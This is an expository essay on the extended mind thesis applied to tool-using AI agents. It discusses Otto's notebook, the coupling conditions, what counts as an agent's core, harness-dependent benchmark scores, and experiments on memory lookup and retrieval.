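# The extended mind thesis applied to tool-using AI agents

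## What does the extended mind thesis claim, and what is a tool-using agent made of?

The extended mind thesis is the claim that parts of the outside world can be parts of a mind, not only aids to it. In *The extended mind*, Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) argued for it with the example of a man with failing memory who relies on a notebook. They concluded that some of his beliefs are in the notebook. Philosophers have disputed this conclusion ever since. Many opponents prefer the embedded view, which holds that thinking depends on tools such as notebooks and calculators but takes place only inside the thinker.

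An AI agent, as software engineers now use the term, is a program in which a language model (a neural network that produces text) works through a task by using tools. It may run code, keep files of notes and search collections of documents. Such an agent depends on its files much as the man depends on his notebook. The question here is whether the agent's tools and files are part of it. Most writing on AI and the extended mind, including Clark's own *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), is about human users instead. For example, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) asks whether a language model can count as an extension of the person who consults it.

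### Inga and Otto

Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Nobody doubts that she believed this before the address came to mind. Philosophers call this a standing belief, one that a person holds while not thinking of it, and most of a person's beliefs at any moment are of this kind. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns, and looks it up when he needs it. He hears of the same exhibition, finds the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street too.

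Inga went to 53rd Street because she wanted to see the exhibition and believed that the museum was there. Clark and Chalmers hold that the same explanation fits Otto, with the notebook entry in place of the memory. The entry exists before he needs it, is available when he does, and determines where he goes. If a memory with these features is enough to give Inga a standing belief, the notebook entry should give Otto one, even while the notebook is shut.

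An obvious objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and forms a belief about the museum's location when he reads it. Clark and Chalmers answer that one could describe Inga the same way: she believes that her memory holds the address, consults her memory, and then believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. Nobody does, because the extra step explains nothing. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the thesis, Clark calls the objection the "Otto 2-step" and reports that it was still the most common one. His answer requires Otto to use the notebook as unthinkingly as Inga uses her memory. If Otto stopped each time to ask whether the notebook was right, his beliefs about the notebook would help explain his walk to the museum, and the description would need the extra step.

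In a variant of the story, Twin Otto is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but he wrote down 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, so he walks there. Because the two men differ only in their notebooks, Clark and Chalmers conclude that the belief about the address is not in the head. Critics reply that a thing can affect behaviour without being part of a mind. Twin Otto is imaginary, but such duplicates are routine in software, where a company can run the same model for thousands of customers, each with different files.

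The example relies on a general rule called the parity principle. Suppose a part of the world contributes to a task through a process that, if it happened inside a head, "we would have no hesitation in recognizing as part of the cognitive process". The rule says that this process is also part of the cognitive process when it happens outside the head. Clark and Chalmers introduced the rule with players of the computer game Tetris, who turn the falling shapes on the screen to see whether they fit. Under the rule, location alone is no reason to deny that something is thought. But the rule doesn't define thought, so it doesn't help a reader who is unsure whether a process would count even inside a head. Clark calls it a rule of thumb. Applying it to a machine also requires deciding what stands in for the head, which isn't necessary in the human case.

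Parity alone would not tell us which notebooks qualify. A tourist who looks up one address in a guidebook has not thereby acquired a new region of memory. Clark and Chalmers therefore list four features of Otto's notebook that make the word "belief" fit, the coupling conditions:

1. *Regularly consulted.* Where the notebook bears on what he is about to do, Otto seldom acts before looking in it.
2. *Easily available.* He can get at the information directly and without trouble.
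3. *Automatically endorsed.* He accepts what he finds there without checking it.
4. *Endorsed in the past.* He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers call the fourth condition, that the person once consciously accepted the belief, "arguable", because people may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. Clark's later list leaves it out. They regard the other three conditions as crucial, but none requires perfection. Otto cannot read his notebook in the shower or in the dark, but Inga also loses access to her memory when she is asleep or drunk. Inga's friend Lucy has a biological memory that is poorly connected to the rest of her brain, but she still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street as long as she can recall the address when she wants it. If she had to struggle to recall it and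 sometimes failed, Clark and Chalmers would hesitate to say she believed it.

The conditions can be met to varying degrees, and Clark and Chalmers accept that intermediate cases may have no definite answer. Clark judges that a brain implant would meet the conditions, but that a book in his home library or Google on a mobile phone would not, because people do not automatically trust what they find there as they do their own memories.

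### Three claims of rising strength

The phrase "extended mind" covers at least three claims, and a person can accept the weaker ones while rejecting the stronger.

The weakest claim is that a process outside the head can be part of a person's thinking. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper does some of the work in the brain and some with the pencil, and on this claim both are part of the calculation. The parity principle is aimed at cases like this. Clark and Chalmers add that the person and the external object act on each other, and that taking the object away lowers the person's competence just as removing part of the brain would. In Clark's restatement of the principle, the object is part of the process "for that time", which may be just a minute.

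A stronger claim is that a record outside the head can itself be a standing belief, as the entry in Otto's notebook is supposed to be. Clark and Chalmers point out that someone could accept everything about pencils and paper and still hold that all beliefs are states of the brain. They wrote the story of Otto to answer this objection. The coupling conditions apply to this claim because a standing belief has to last through long periods when nobody is using it. Clark and Chalmers do not extend the claim to everything mental, and they allow that conscious experience may depend only on what is inside the head.

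The strongest claim is that Otto himself is a system made up of a human organism and a notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that a person's standing beliefs are part of who that person is, and some of Otto's are in the notebook, so part of Otto is in the notebook. They say that rejecting this conclusion would mean limiting the self to whatever is passing through the mind at the moment, which would leave very little of a person from one hour to the next. This is the least developed of their arguments. One might reply that people *have* beliefs without being composed of them, so the notebook could contain one of Otto's beliefs without being part of Otto. The claim also has greater consequences than the others. Clark and Chalmers suggest that if it is true, interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

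A tool-using AI agent provides a test case for each claim. One question is whether a Python program the agent runs to do a calculation is part of its reasoning while it runs. Another is whether the notes the agent keeps in files count as its beliefs. Anyone who wants to examine, restrict or copy "the agent" also has to know whether the term includes those files.

The few works that apply the thesis to the AI system itself stay close to the claim about processes. *The Library Theorem* (2026) treats a language model with an indexed file system as a different cognitive system from the model alone, and holds that the files partly constitute its reasoning capacity. In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) turn the coupling conditions into an engineering standard. A store qualifies as an agent's working memory if reading it takes little time compared with a step of reasoning and the agent's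 software actually consults it.

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, judged that the thesis did not apply to a system they had built themselves. "Digital Andy" answers questions about Clark's philosophy by combining an OpenAI model with a database of his publications. It resembles Otto with his notebook in that its answers draw on a store outside the neural network. But Otto opens his notebook himself, whereas in Digital Andy a separate application uses the user's question to search the database and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. Smart and colleagues expected this difficulty to fade with newer "agentic" models, which start their own searches, and noted in a footnote that they disagreed about how much it mattered. Since Clark is an originator of the thesis, their disagreement suggests that the 1998 conditions are not enough to settle the matter.

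They also offer a way around the worry that a language model has no mind to extend. A reader who dislikes calling the model's operations cognitive can call them computational and ask whether the computation extends beyond the model. This substitution works well enough for the claim about processes, but it does little for the claim about beliefs, because a computation can run without involving any beliefs.

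### The parts of an agent

A hypothetical "repair agent" has to fix a small firm's bookkeeping program. The tax totals in the firm's quarterly reports differ by a few cents from the tax the firm owes on its invoices. The agent works on the fault in three sessions on different days. It keeps a notes file, runs Python programs, and can search 5,000 pages of documentation on the bookkeeping program and the tax rules behind it. It starts its own searches, so the objection to Digital Andy does not apply.

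The central part of the agent is a language model. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which stay fixed while the agent works. The model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can produce from its weights without looking anything up. For the repair agent, this includes Python and much of general bookkeeping, but not this firm's program, which was not in the model's training data.

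The model processes text in units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Its context window is the text it can read at one step, and the window has a maximum size. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's programming agent Codex, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) notes that this limit covers both input and output. The model can use only its weights and the text in the window. It does not retain the conversation between steps, so Codex sends the whole history again with every request.

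Current models usually write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This reasoning is also text and takes up room in the context window. Bolin shows that Codex sends earlier reasoning back to the model, in encrypted form, with the next request. So when the repair agent builds on a conclusion from a minute ago, it receives that conclusion as part of its input, just as it receives a page of documentation.

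The harness is the ordinary software around the model that assembles its input, carries out its requests and manages its memory. When the history grows too long for the window, the Codex harness "compacts" it, replacing the full record with a shorter set of items. *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes how the AI company Anthropic runs agents built on its model Claude, separates the harness from the session, a complete log of events, and the sandbox, a closed-off computing environment in which the model's code can run without harming anything else. Anthropic's engineers call the model and harness together the "brain", and the sandboxes and tools the "hands". They drew the line there so that each component could crash and restart without taking down the others, which is a sound engineering reason but not evidence about where a mind ends.

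The repair agent's code interpreter, which executes its Python, runs in such a sandbox. In Anthropic's design, the harness passes every tool a name and an input and gets back a string of text. The model writes the code and later reads the output, but it never handles the running program.

The notes file, or scratch file, is a plain text file that the model writes and reopens through tool calls. It is useful because it outlasts the context window. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes such stores as turning a problem of recall into one of recognition and retrieval, since the model doesn't need to retain a fact as long as it can find it again and recognize that it matters.

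Searching the documentation takes more steps. At roughly 500 words a page, its 5,000 pages come to more than three million tokens, too many for the repair agent's window, which we can assume holds one million. Smart and colleagues describe how such a search works in Digital Andy. Software first cut Clark's 58 publications into 7,931 paragraphs. A second, smaller model then converted each paragraph into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings received similar lists. The same model converts each question, and the application fetches the 20 paragraphs whose numbers are closest to the question's. The size of the pieces matters. For a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, the system found the right passage when it searched by paragraph but not when it searched by whole section, because the numbers for a long section capture less of its detail.

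The model's external store consists of the notes, databases and document collections that it can read only through tool calls. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likens the context window to working memory, the weights to long-term knowledge and the external store to a notebook. Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, sort an agent's information in nearly the same way, but without the notebook comparison. That comparison makes the repair agent's notes file the counterpart of Otto's notebook, but it does not show that the file meets the four conditions.

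### The repair agent at work

On the first day, the user asks the agent to find out why the tax totals are wrong. The harness assembles a prompt in the pattern Bolin describes: general instructions, a description of each available tool, the agent's working folder, and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and writes, as part of its reasoning, that the program may be rounding the tax on every line of an invoice when it should round once at the end. It then produces a tool call instead of an answer. The tool call is a short piece of structured text that names the Python tool and contains a few lines of code. The code calculates the tax by both methods for an invoice with three items at €1.12 each, taxed at 20 per cent.

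Once the model's step ends, the harness recognises the tool call, runs the code in the sandbox and collects the output, which is 66 cents with rounding on each line and 67 with rounding at the end. It appends the call and the output to the earlier text and sends everything to the model again. The text now includes the request, the model's hypothesis, the code and the two figures, and the model can take the next step, such as searching the documentation for the rounding rule. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user that contains no tool call. According to Bolin, a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

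By the end of the first session, the agent has found the rounding rule. It records in the notes file that the program rounds every line, that the documentation requires rounding only once per invoice, and that the program still needs to be fixed. When the session closes, the contents of the context window are lost. The engineer Artem Bredikhin called every new context window "amnesia" in a comment quoted in an InfoQ (2026) report on long-running agents.

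On the second day, the same weights run again with the standing instructions and a new message from the user. The instructions require the model to read the notes file first, but the harness does not load the file automatically, so the model has to make a tool call to read it. The call adds the three notes to the context window. The agent rewrites the faulty routine and adds a note that two old quarterly reports still contain wrong figures. On the third day, it reads the notes again, corrects the two reports, runs its tests and tells the user the work is finished.

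If the note from the first day had stated the rule backwards, a model with the same weights would have opened the file on the second morning and left the program unchanged, unless it had checked the documentation again.

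## What is the inside that an AI agent's tools would extend?

The parity principle compares an outside process with one in the head, but the repair agent has no obvious counterpart to Otto's brain. Its weights are on a server, its harness may run on a second machine, and its notes file may be on a third. So anyone who asks whether the notes file extends the agent first has to identify the agent's core, which is what the agent is without the file.

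The choice of core can decide in advance whether an agent's tools extend it. Nearly everything the agent uses is an extension if the core is very small, and nothing is if the core is very large. In both cases, the answer would have little to do with how the agent uses its notes. Someone has to choose the boundary unless it can be derived from a formal definition, as some researchers try to do.

### Four candidates for the core

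There are four natural places to draw the line, and each sorts the repair agent's parts differently.

| Core | Inside from the start | Could count as extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | Weights and a single forward pass | Context window, chain of thought, harness, interpreter, notes file, documentation |
| Model with its context | The bare model, context window and chain of thought | Harness, interpreter, notes file, documentation |
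| Model with its harness | The model, its context and the harness | Interpreter, notes file, documentation |
| Whole system | All of the parts above | None of them |

The bare model consists of the weights and a forward pass, the computation that predicts the next token from the text in the window. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, points out that a language model is, strictly speaking, only its architecture and trained parameters. If the inside is only the bare model, it includes the repair agent's knowledge of Python but not the hypothesis about rounding that the model wrote a minute ago, which reaches the model as input. The agent's thinking would then extend beyond its core before it had used any tools, much as a person's thinking does with pencil and paper.

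A core this small cannot do what the coupling conditions describe. One forward pass produces one token, and a call to open the notes file takes a dozen or more, so nothing that lasts for only one pass can consult a file. The weights last longer, but they don't change when the agent discovers the rounding rule. What a model can do with a fact also depends on whether the fact is in its weights or its context window. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the "reversal curse", in which a model that learned the name of a celebrity's parent in training often cannot name the celebrity when given the parent, though it can do so easily when the facts are in its context window.

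Chalmers himself prefers a core that includes the context. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that people talk to "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads". He calls them quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if one can interpret its behaviour as if it had the belief, which leaves open whether it has a mind at all. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, sets out how Chalmers gets there by elimination:

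1. The weights are only numbers, and they compute nothing until hardware runs them.
2. A particular piece of hardware will not do either, because providers spread one conversation over several processors and move it between them without the user noticing.
3. A "virtual instance" is a running copy of the model that different hardware implements over time. But a provider can switch models in the middle of a conversation, and this does not seem to destroy the interlocutor.
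4. What remains is the thread, a series of instances in which each one receives the conversational history from the one before. Chalmers describes this link as roughly a "memory" relation.

If the core is such a thread, the rounding hypothesis is inside, and so is any page of documentation the agent has just read. It is harder to say whether the notes file is inside. The history of the repair agent's first session never reaches the second, so on Chalmers's definition the three sessions are three threads. The notes file is then more like a letter from one agent to the next than like Otto's notebook. If we relax the definition so that three notes carry enough memory to continue the thread, then the file makes the three sessions one agent, and it would be odd to call the file an extension of an agent that would not exist without it. Compaction also challenges the strict definition, since a harness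 such as Codex's passes on a shortened history even within a session.

Congdon agrees that the thread is the best of Chalmers's options but doubts that it has much unity. An engineer could in principle alternate between two different models from one token to the next, and Congdon expects, without having tried it, that the text would still be coherent. He concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of the single token, which the model produces from its weights and the preceding text. That would point back towards the bare model as the inside. But his example could equally support Chalmers. If two models can take turns and still produce one coherent line of thought, the shared text seems to contribute more to the agent's unity than either set of weights does.

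A related proposal is that the mind originates partly outside the machine. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends "realism about characters", the view that the character a user talks to is a real entity with a mind. On this view, the character emerges as the user and the model each predict what the other will do. This account fits a long conversation better than it fits the repair agent, which can work for long stretches without hearing from its user.

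Adding the harness to the model gives a core that engineers would recognise. *Agentic Large Language Models* defines an agent by the equation "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". This core is also the most like Otto, since the same model and software are there each morning and can open the notes file. Shanahan gives a philosophical reason for looking beyond the model. He denies that a simple question-answering program has beliefs, properly speaking, but says that the idea of the whole system having them at least makes sense. According to *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), the need for caution about the word "belief" lessens as engineers add capabilities. Neither a simple chatbot nor the repair agent can check whether a pot is full of water, but the repair agent can run the bookkeeping program and see the total it produces.

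The weakness of this core is that its boundary depends on small engineering decisions. If an engineer changed the repair agent's harness to load the notes file at the start of every session, the same three sentences would reach the model the same way its standing instructions do, and the file would look like part of the harness's own memory management. A line or two of code would have moved the file from outside the core to inside it. That may be the right result, since Inga's memories also come to mind without her deciding to look for them. But two agents with identical notes could then differ in whether those notes are an extension.

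If the core is the whole system, the notes file was always inside it, and the repair agent's tools are parts of the agent just as brain regions are parts of Inga. Only things the agent works on, like the firm's bookkeeping program, remain outside. The whole system still needs a boundary. Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, asks whether a model with a search engine includes every web page in the index, and whether a model with a Python shell includes all of Python. He suggests defining the system separately for each operation, so that it includes the model, the calls it makes and at least the pages it reads. By that rule, the repair agent's system includes only the documentation pages it reads, such as the one with the rounding rule, and never all 5,000. The rule suits the claim that outside processes can be part of thinking, but it works badly for standing beliefs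 because the notes file would drop out of the agent every night.

### Three views of what the agent is

In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) give the fullest defence of counting the store as part of the agent. Their example is Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants are language agents. Each inhabitant has a text file called the memory stream, which holds its observations, beliefs, desires and plans. The language model gives every entry an importance score as the software records it. The file soon becomes too long for the model to read in full, so a retrieval function ranks the entries by a weighted sum of their importance, recency and relevance to the situation. Only the highest-ranking entries affect what the agent does next. At the end of each day, the model uses the stream to write a plan for the following day. The agents also "reflect", meaning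 that the model generates general questions about recent events, answers them, and stores the answers in the stream.

On this view, one of these sentences is a belief because of the role the architecture gives it. A person's belief that she is eating and her desire to be eating have the same content but differ in how they enter into her planning. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the same idea to stored sentences. The language model only supplies the processing, and they say it wouldn't matter if several models shared the work or if ordinary hand-written code did some of it. So the memory stream is the agent's own memory and doesn't extend the agent, just as Inga's memory doesn't extend her.

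Clark and Chalmers start from nearly the same premise, but they call Otto's notebook an extension because he had a brain before he had the notebook. A Smallville agent never existed without its memory stream. If one accepts the premise, there seems to be little reason to say that the stream extends something smaller.

This account applies less clearly to the repair agent than to agents whose designers built in a memory with a fixed role. In Smallville, the software decides which entries reach the model and when. The repair agent reads both its folder of notes and its documentation through tool calls, and nothing in the software marks the notes as beliefs and the documentation as reading matter. The only difference is the standing instruction to read the notes first. One could count that instruction as part of the architecture, but the model might not follow it, and then the notes would not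 play the role that was supposed to make them beliefs. In addition, the note that the program still needs to be fixed functions as a plan at least as much as a belief.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, object at an earlier point. They draw on embodied theories of mind, which tie minds to bodies and their activity, and argue that a language model is not an autonomous agent. They give three conditions:

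- *Individuality.* An agent is the product of its own activity. A language model is not, and its activity does not even affect it directly.
- *Normativity.* An agent generates its own norms or goals, which a language model does not do.
- *Interactional asymmetry.* An agent is the origin and sustained source of its dealings with its environment. A language model fails this condition in part.

They instead describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks", an automaton that can converse and carry out tasks that have a purpose without having purposes of its own. If they are right, there is no agent for a notes file to extend.

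The individuality condition helps explain why Otto's case is so easy to set up. His body maintains itself with or without the notebook, so there is already an Otto to add the notebook to. The repair agent's weights come from a company's training run, not from anything the agent does. The larger system, which includes the agent's stores, comes somewhat closer to meeting the condition. What the agent writes on the first day changes what it does on the second, so the system's activity affects the system itself, provided that the file is part of it. The system also starts its own searches. But it does not build or maintain itself, and it took its goal from the user. Adding the stores therefore weakens the objection without removing it, and does so only if one already counts the stores as part of the agent.

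Barandiaran and Almendros give serious reasons to doubt that there is an agent at all. Their doubts weaken the claim that an agent is made up of a model and its files, since that claim requires an agent. The claim about processes requires only a computation that runs partly outside the model, and a library-that-talks can take part in one.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* treats the model, the system and the environment as separate units of analysis, without choosing one as the agent's core, and notes that studies of machine cognition differ in which one they examine. (The European Union's AI Act likewise has separate rules for models and systems.) The textbook separates them because a system can have a capacity that its model lacks. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, for example, models failed to coordinate until researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and verification,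 after which they played reasonably well. Similarly, an agent that has to navigate could keep a map in a file or write a program that simulates the place, and the textbook would then attribute the world model to the system. However, it finds the evidence on agents in interaction sparse, so most of what researchers know about machine understanding or self-knowledge concerns the model alone.

Trott gives a practical reason for keeping the units apart. A language model with a calculator will probably do arithmetic more accurately than one without, and a developer building a maths tutor needs to know whether the model alone or the model with the calculator produced the good results. The distinction also matters for theory. If only a model with an added working memory could pass tests of understanding other people's minds, the result would not be evidence that learning from language alone is enough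 to pass them.

Allowing several units removes part of the dispute. "The notes file extends the model" and "the notes file is part of the system" can both be true, because one is about the model and the other is about the system. Allowing several units doesn't settle which of them, if any, believes that the program rounds every line, but it lets the choice of core depend on the question. For questions about notes, documents and code, the useful cores are the model with its context and the model with its harness. Notes, documents and code start outside both cores, so the coupling conditions can be applied to them.

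### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

A recent test result shows how much can depend on the choice between those two cores. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores of OpenAI's September 2026 model on two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model decide what to keep in its notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and to compact long histories.

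Astra's best scores were 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter. These scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but with both at the maximum setting the gap is almost as wide (62.7 against 98.6). The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights that with the reasoning setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than on the Standard harness at the maximum setting.

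OpenAI had complained about the official harness two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that the harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. They concluded that the harness caused much of the model's confusion. ARC Prize replies, in effect, that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with a minimal harness, and that a shared one allows a fair comparison between companies. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize publishes both of Astra's scores as its own results, so the gap between them is not in doubt.

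Which score belongs to the agent depends on what counts as its core. If the core is the bare model, neither score does, because a single forward pass does not play a game. If the core includes the chain of thought, the 99.9 per cent score is more plausibly the agent's, since a harness that drops earlier reasoning tests the agent with part of its memory missing. If the core includes the harness, there were two agents with the same model, each with its own score. This last answer seems the most natural because it accounts for both scores without treating either as a distorted measurement of the other agent.

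ARC Prize also ran Astra on a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find its way, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what it saw. ARC Prize says these results are the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who took the test had no code interpreter or scratch pad. Yet the Standard harness lets Astra keep written notes, and ARC Prize doesn't add this caveat to those scores. The difference makes sense if the notes stand in for what a human player remembers, while the code has no counterpart in what players could do unaided. This reasoning applies the parity principle, with the human head as the standard. Whether the repair agent's notes file should be treated like Astra's notes depends on whether the agent uses it as a person uses memory.

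## Does an agent consult its notes and documents as regularly and easily as a memory?

Clark and Chalmers' first coupling condition is that Otto habitually uses his notebook, so that when it bears on a decision he "will rarely take action without consulting it". The second is that the information in the notebook is "directly available without difficulty". An agent could meet either condition without the other. The repair agent might be able to open its notes file within a millisecond but never do so, or it might open the file every morning and fail to find the line it needs.

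Agents can access their notes and documents fairly easily when engineers have built the store sensibly. They are worse at consulting them regularly, at least when the harness lets the model decide whether to look. Clark and Chalmers would count this against the agents. They imagine someone who often acts without opening his Filofax, a paper organiser, and sometimes answers "I don't know" when he could find the answer in it. They say its contents count less clearly as part of what he believes.

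### A time budget for lookups

In their standard for working memory, Khan and Lipizzi measure availability by speed, which is not part of either condition. They compare the time a lookup takes with the time a language model takes for one step of reasoning, which they put at about one second.

Suppose that a step of reasoning takes *r* seconds, a lookup takes *c* seconds, and the agent makes *f* lookups per step. A step with its lookups then takes *r* + *fc* seconds. A designer decides that lookups may use at most a share *b* of this time. At the limit, *fc* = *b*(*r* + *fc*). Collecting the lookup terms on one side gives *fc*(1 − *b*) = *br*, and so

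*f* = (*b* / (1 − *b*)) × (*r* / *c*)

With *b* = 0.1 and *r* = 1 second, the first factor is one ninth, so the agent can spend about 0.11 seconds on lookups for every second of reasoning. The number of lookups that fit into that time depends on where the software runs. As in Digital Andy, each lookup converts the query into numbers and then searches the store for the closest entries. Khan and Lipizzi give figures for three arrangements.

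| Arrangement | Time per lookup (*c*) | Lookups per step (*f*) |
|---|---|---|
| Store and conversion both inside the agent's own program | 116.6 microseconds | about 953 |
| Store inside the program, conversion over the network | 202 milliseconds | 0.55 |
| Cloud store, conversion over the network | 312 milliseconds | 0.36 |

With the cloud store, the agent can make roughly one lookup every three steps. Moving the store into the agent's program hardly helps if the conversion still happens on a remote server.

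The one-tenth share is a designer's choice. If lookups could take a quarter of the agent's time, even a cloud store would allow one per step. Human memory also falls far short of 953 lookups per step, so a store can match it with far fewer. Khan and Lipizzi put a person's access to working memory at 50 to 200 milliseconds, which by the same formula allows between about 0.6 and 2 lookups per step.

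Clark and Chalmers ask for even less, since they say Lucy has a belief about the museum even though her memory is poorly connected. Otto needs seconds to find a page, so his notebook is too slow to count as working memory under Khan and Lipizzi's formula. Khan and Lipizzi accept this and classify the notebook as extended long-term memory. Their formula is therefore stricter than the second coupling condition, which only requires that a standing belief be available without difficulty when the person wants it. A lookup of 312 milliseconds easily meets that condition.

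The formula also leaves out the extra step that agents like the repair agent need when the model itself decides to look something up. The model has to write a tool call and then read the result in a further step. In Khan and Lipizzi's records, every save or recall was a separate exchange in which the model reread its visible context. If a lookup takes a whole extra step, *c* is about as large as *r*, and the formula allows only one lookup every nine steps, however fast the store is. The figure of 953 applies to lookups that ordinary code makes on the model's behalf.

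### What happened when lookups were slow

Khan and Lipizzi tested whether slow lookups lead to worse work. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, sorted 24 security alerts in four batches of six. Twelve alerts repeated earlier ones in different words. Each model could see only its last four exchanges, so much of its earlier work was out of view. For each alert, it decided whether to investigate or to skip it as a duplicate. Before any investigation went ahead, ordinary code called the "guard" searched the store for an earlier investigation of the same incident and blocked the new one if it found a match.

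The guard could spend at most 100 milliseconds per batch on lookups, and the experimenters added a delay to each lookup. With no added delay, or a delay of 5 milliseconds, neither model investigated anything twice. At 30 milliseconds, the models repeated an average of 4.0 to 4.4 investigations, and at 110 milliseconds they repeated 7.2 of the possible 12. They recognised only about five of the duplicates without help.

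These results depend on the experimenters' time limit. The limit was 100 milliseconds, so the guard never ran when a lookup took 110 milliseconds. The store would have returned the same correct answers at every speed. Without a limit, the agent would have taken longer but made no more mistakes than before. When Khan and Lipizzi raised the limit to 500 milliseconds for GPT-5 nano, the repeats at the longest delay fell from 7.2 to 1.6. The experiment shows how much an agent loses when it skips lookups, and slowness is only one possible reason for skipping them.

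A simpler arrangement did almost as well as the fast guard. The harness copied the store's contents into the context window once, at the start of each batch, and the models repeated only 0.4 to 0.6 investigations on average. This copy cannot reveal duplicates that arise within the batch, but one reading was enough for anything the agent had learned earlier. The repair agent's notes also record things it learned earlier, on previous days.

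### Finding the right page

A store can be fast and still make a fact hard to get, if the agent has to read many pages to find it. *The Library Theorem*, by Zachary Mainen, calculates how many pages the agent must read when the fact is on one of *N* pages and it cannot tell which without reading them. The agent may have to read all *N*, and if the fact is equally likely to be on any page, it will read (*N* + 1)/2 on average.

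If the store has an index, and each index page has *m* entries that lead either to further index pages or to pages of content, then each index page the agent reads narrows the search to one part in *m*. The agent therefore needs to read at most log*ₘ* *N* index pages, rounded up, plus one page of content. With 100 entries per index page, the repair agent can find a page in its 5,000 pages of documentation by reading three pages instead of about 2,500.

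An index saves more reading when an agent keeps adding to its store and consults it at every step. If the agent adds one page per step for 1,000 steps and makes one search each time, it will read about 250,000 pages without an index and at most 3,000 with one. Without an index, an agent that better meets the first condition, regular use, has to read more because it fails the second, easy access.

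Mainen tested the theory on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The agent had to find the four-letter string paired with a given four-digit number, in a store with ten such pairs on each page. With 500 pairs, it read a median of 21 pages without an index and one page with an index, not counting the index itself. Accuracy was 94 per cent in both cases, but each search used about 25,000 tokens without an index and 1,800 with one. When Mainen shuffled the index so that its entries led to the wrong pages, accuracy fell to 58 per cent, which confirms that the model was relying on the index.

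How easily an agent can consult a store also depends partly on the model. When the pages were in numerical order but had no index, an agent could in principle find the right one by repeatedly halving the range. GPT-4o-mini lost track and read 21 pages, while the newer GPT-5.4 needed only five. With an index, both models needed only one page, so adding the index helped more than using the newer model.

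Many agents search by meaning instead of using an index, and such a search returns only entries that resemble the query. *Keep It InMind* (2026) gives the example of a user who keeps a cat and makes a request that involves lilies, which are toxic to cats. The store contains the fact that the user has a cat, but even a search for what might make lilies dangerous to this user doesn't find it, because the fact doesn't resemble the query. Searching for "does the user keep a cat?" would work, but however fast the search is, the model must first recall the danger to cats by itself.

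*MemAudit* (2026) reports the same gap more generally, by comparing everything in an agent's store with what normal retrieval returns. It finds that evidence is often stored but not retrieved. A fact that retrieval often misses is like an address that Lucy often fails to recall, and Clark and Chalmers hesitate to say that she has a belief in that case.

An agent can perform much worse when it relies on a memory system than when it is given the correct memories. In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model carried out everyday tasks for simulated users over 25 sessions each. Later requests left out preferences and procedures that the user had already explained. The model completed 83.9 per cent of the sessions that required tools when the researchers supplied the correct memories, but only 26.3 per cent with the best of three memory systems built into existing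 harnesses.

A system may have recorded facts badly, so not all of this gap is a failure to find them. Qin and colleagues examined the failures of three memory systems and found that relevant evidence was missing altogether in 40.2 per cent of failures in early sessions and 27.1 per cent in late ones. In the rest, the system retrieved the facts without the connection between them, or retrieved an entry that did not apply. These two kinds of failure were already the majority in early sessions, and their share increased as the record grew.

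### When the model doesn't look

In Khan and Lipizzi's second experiment, the store was always fast, so slow access could not explain any failures. A user planning a trip mentioned five lasting constraints, such as being vegetarian, and asked the agent to list them at the end of the six-turn conversation. The agent could see only the last four messages. Khan and Lipizzi tested four models, from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5.5, five times each.

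Without memory tools, the models recalled none of the five constraints. With tools to save and recall facts, they recalled between 3.6 and 4.8 on average. The stores kept everything the agents saved, but the agents could no longer see it, so they saved the same constraints again in different words, and some stores grew to 17 entries. Each agent then read its store once, and that read returned only eight entries, several of them duplicates. When Khan and Lipizzi added code that silently blocked duplicate saves, the averages rose to between 4.8 and 5.0.

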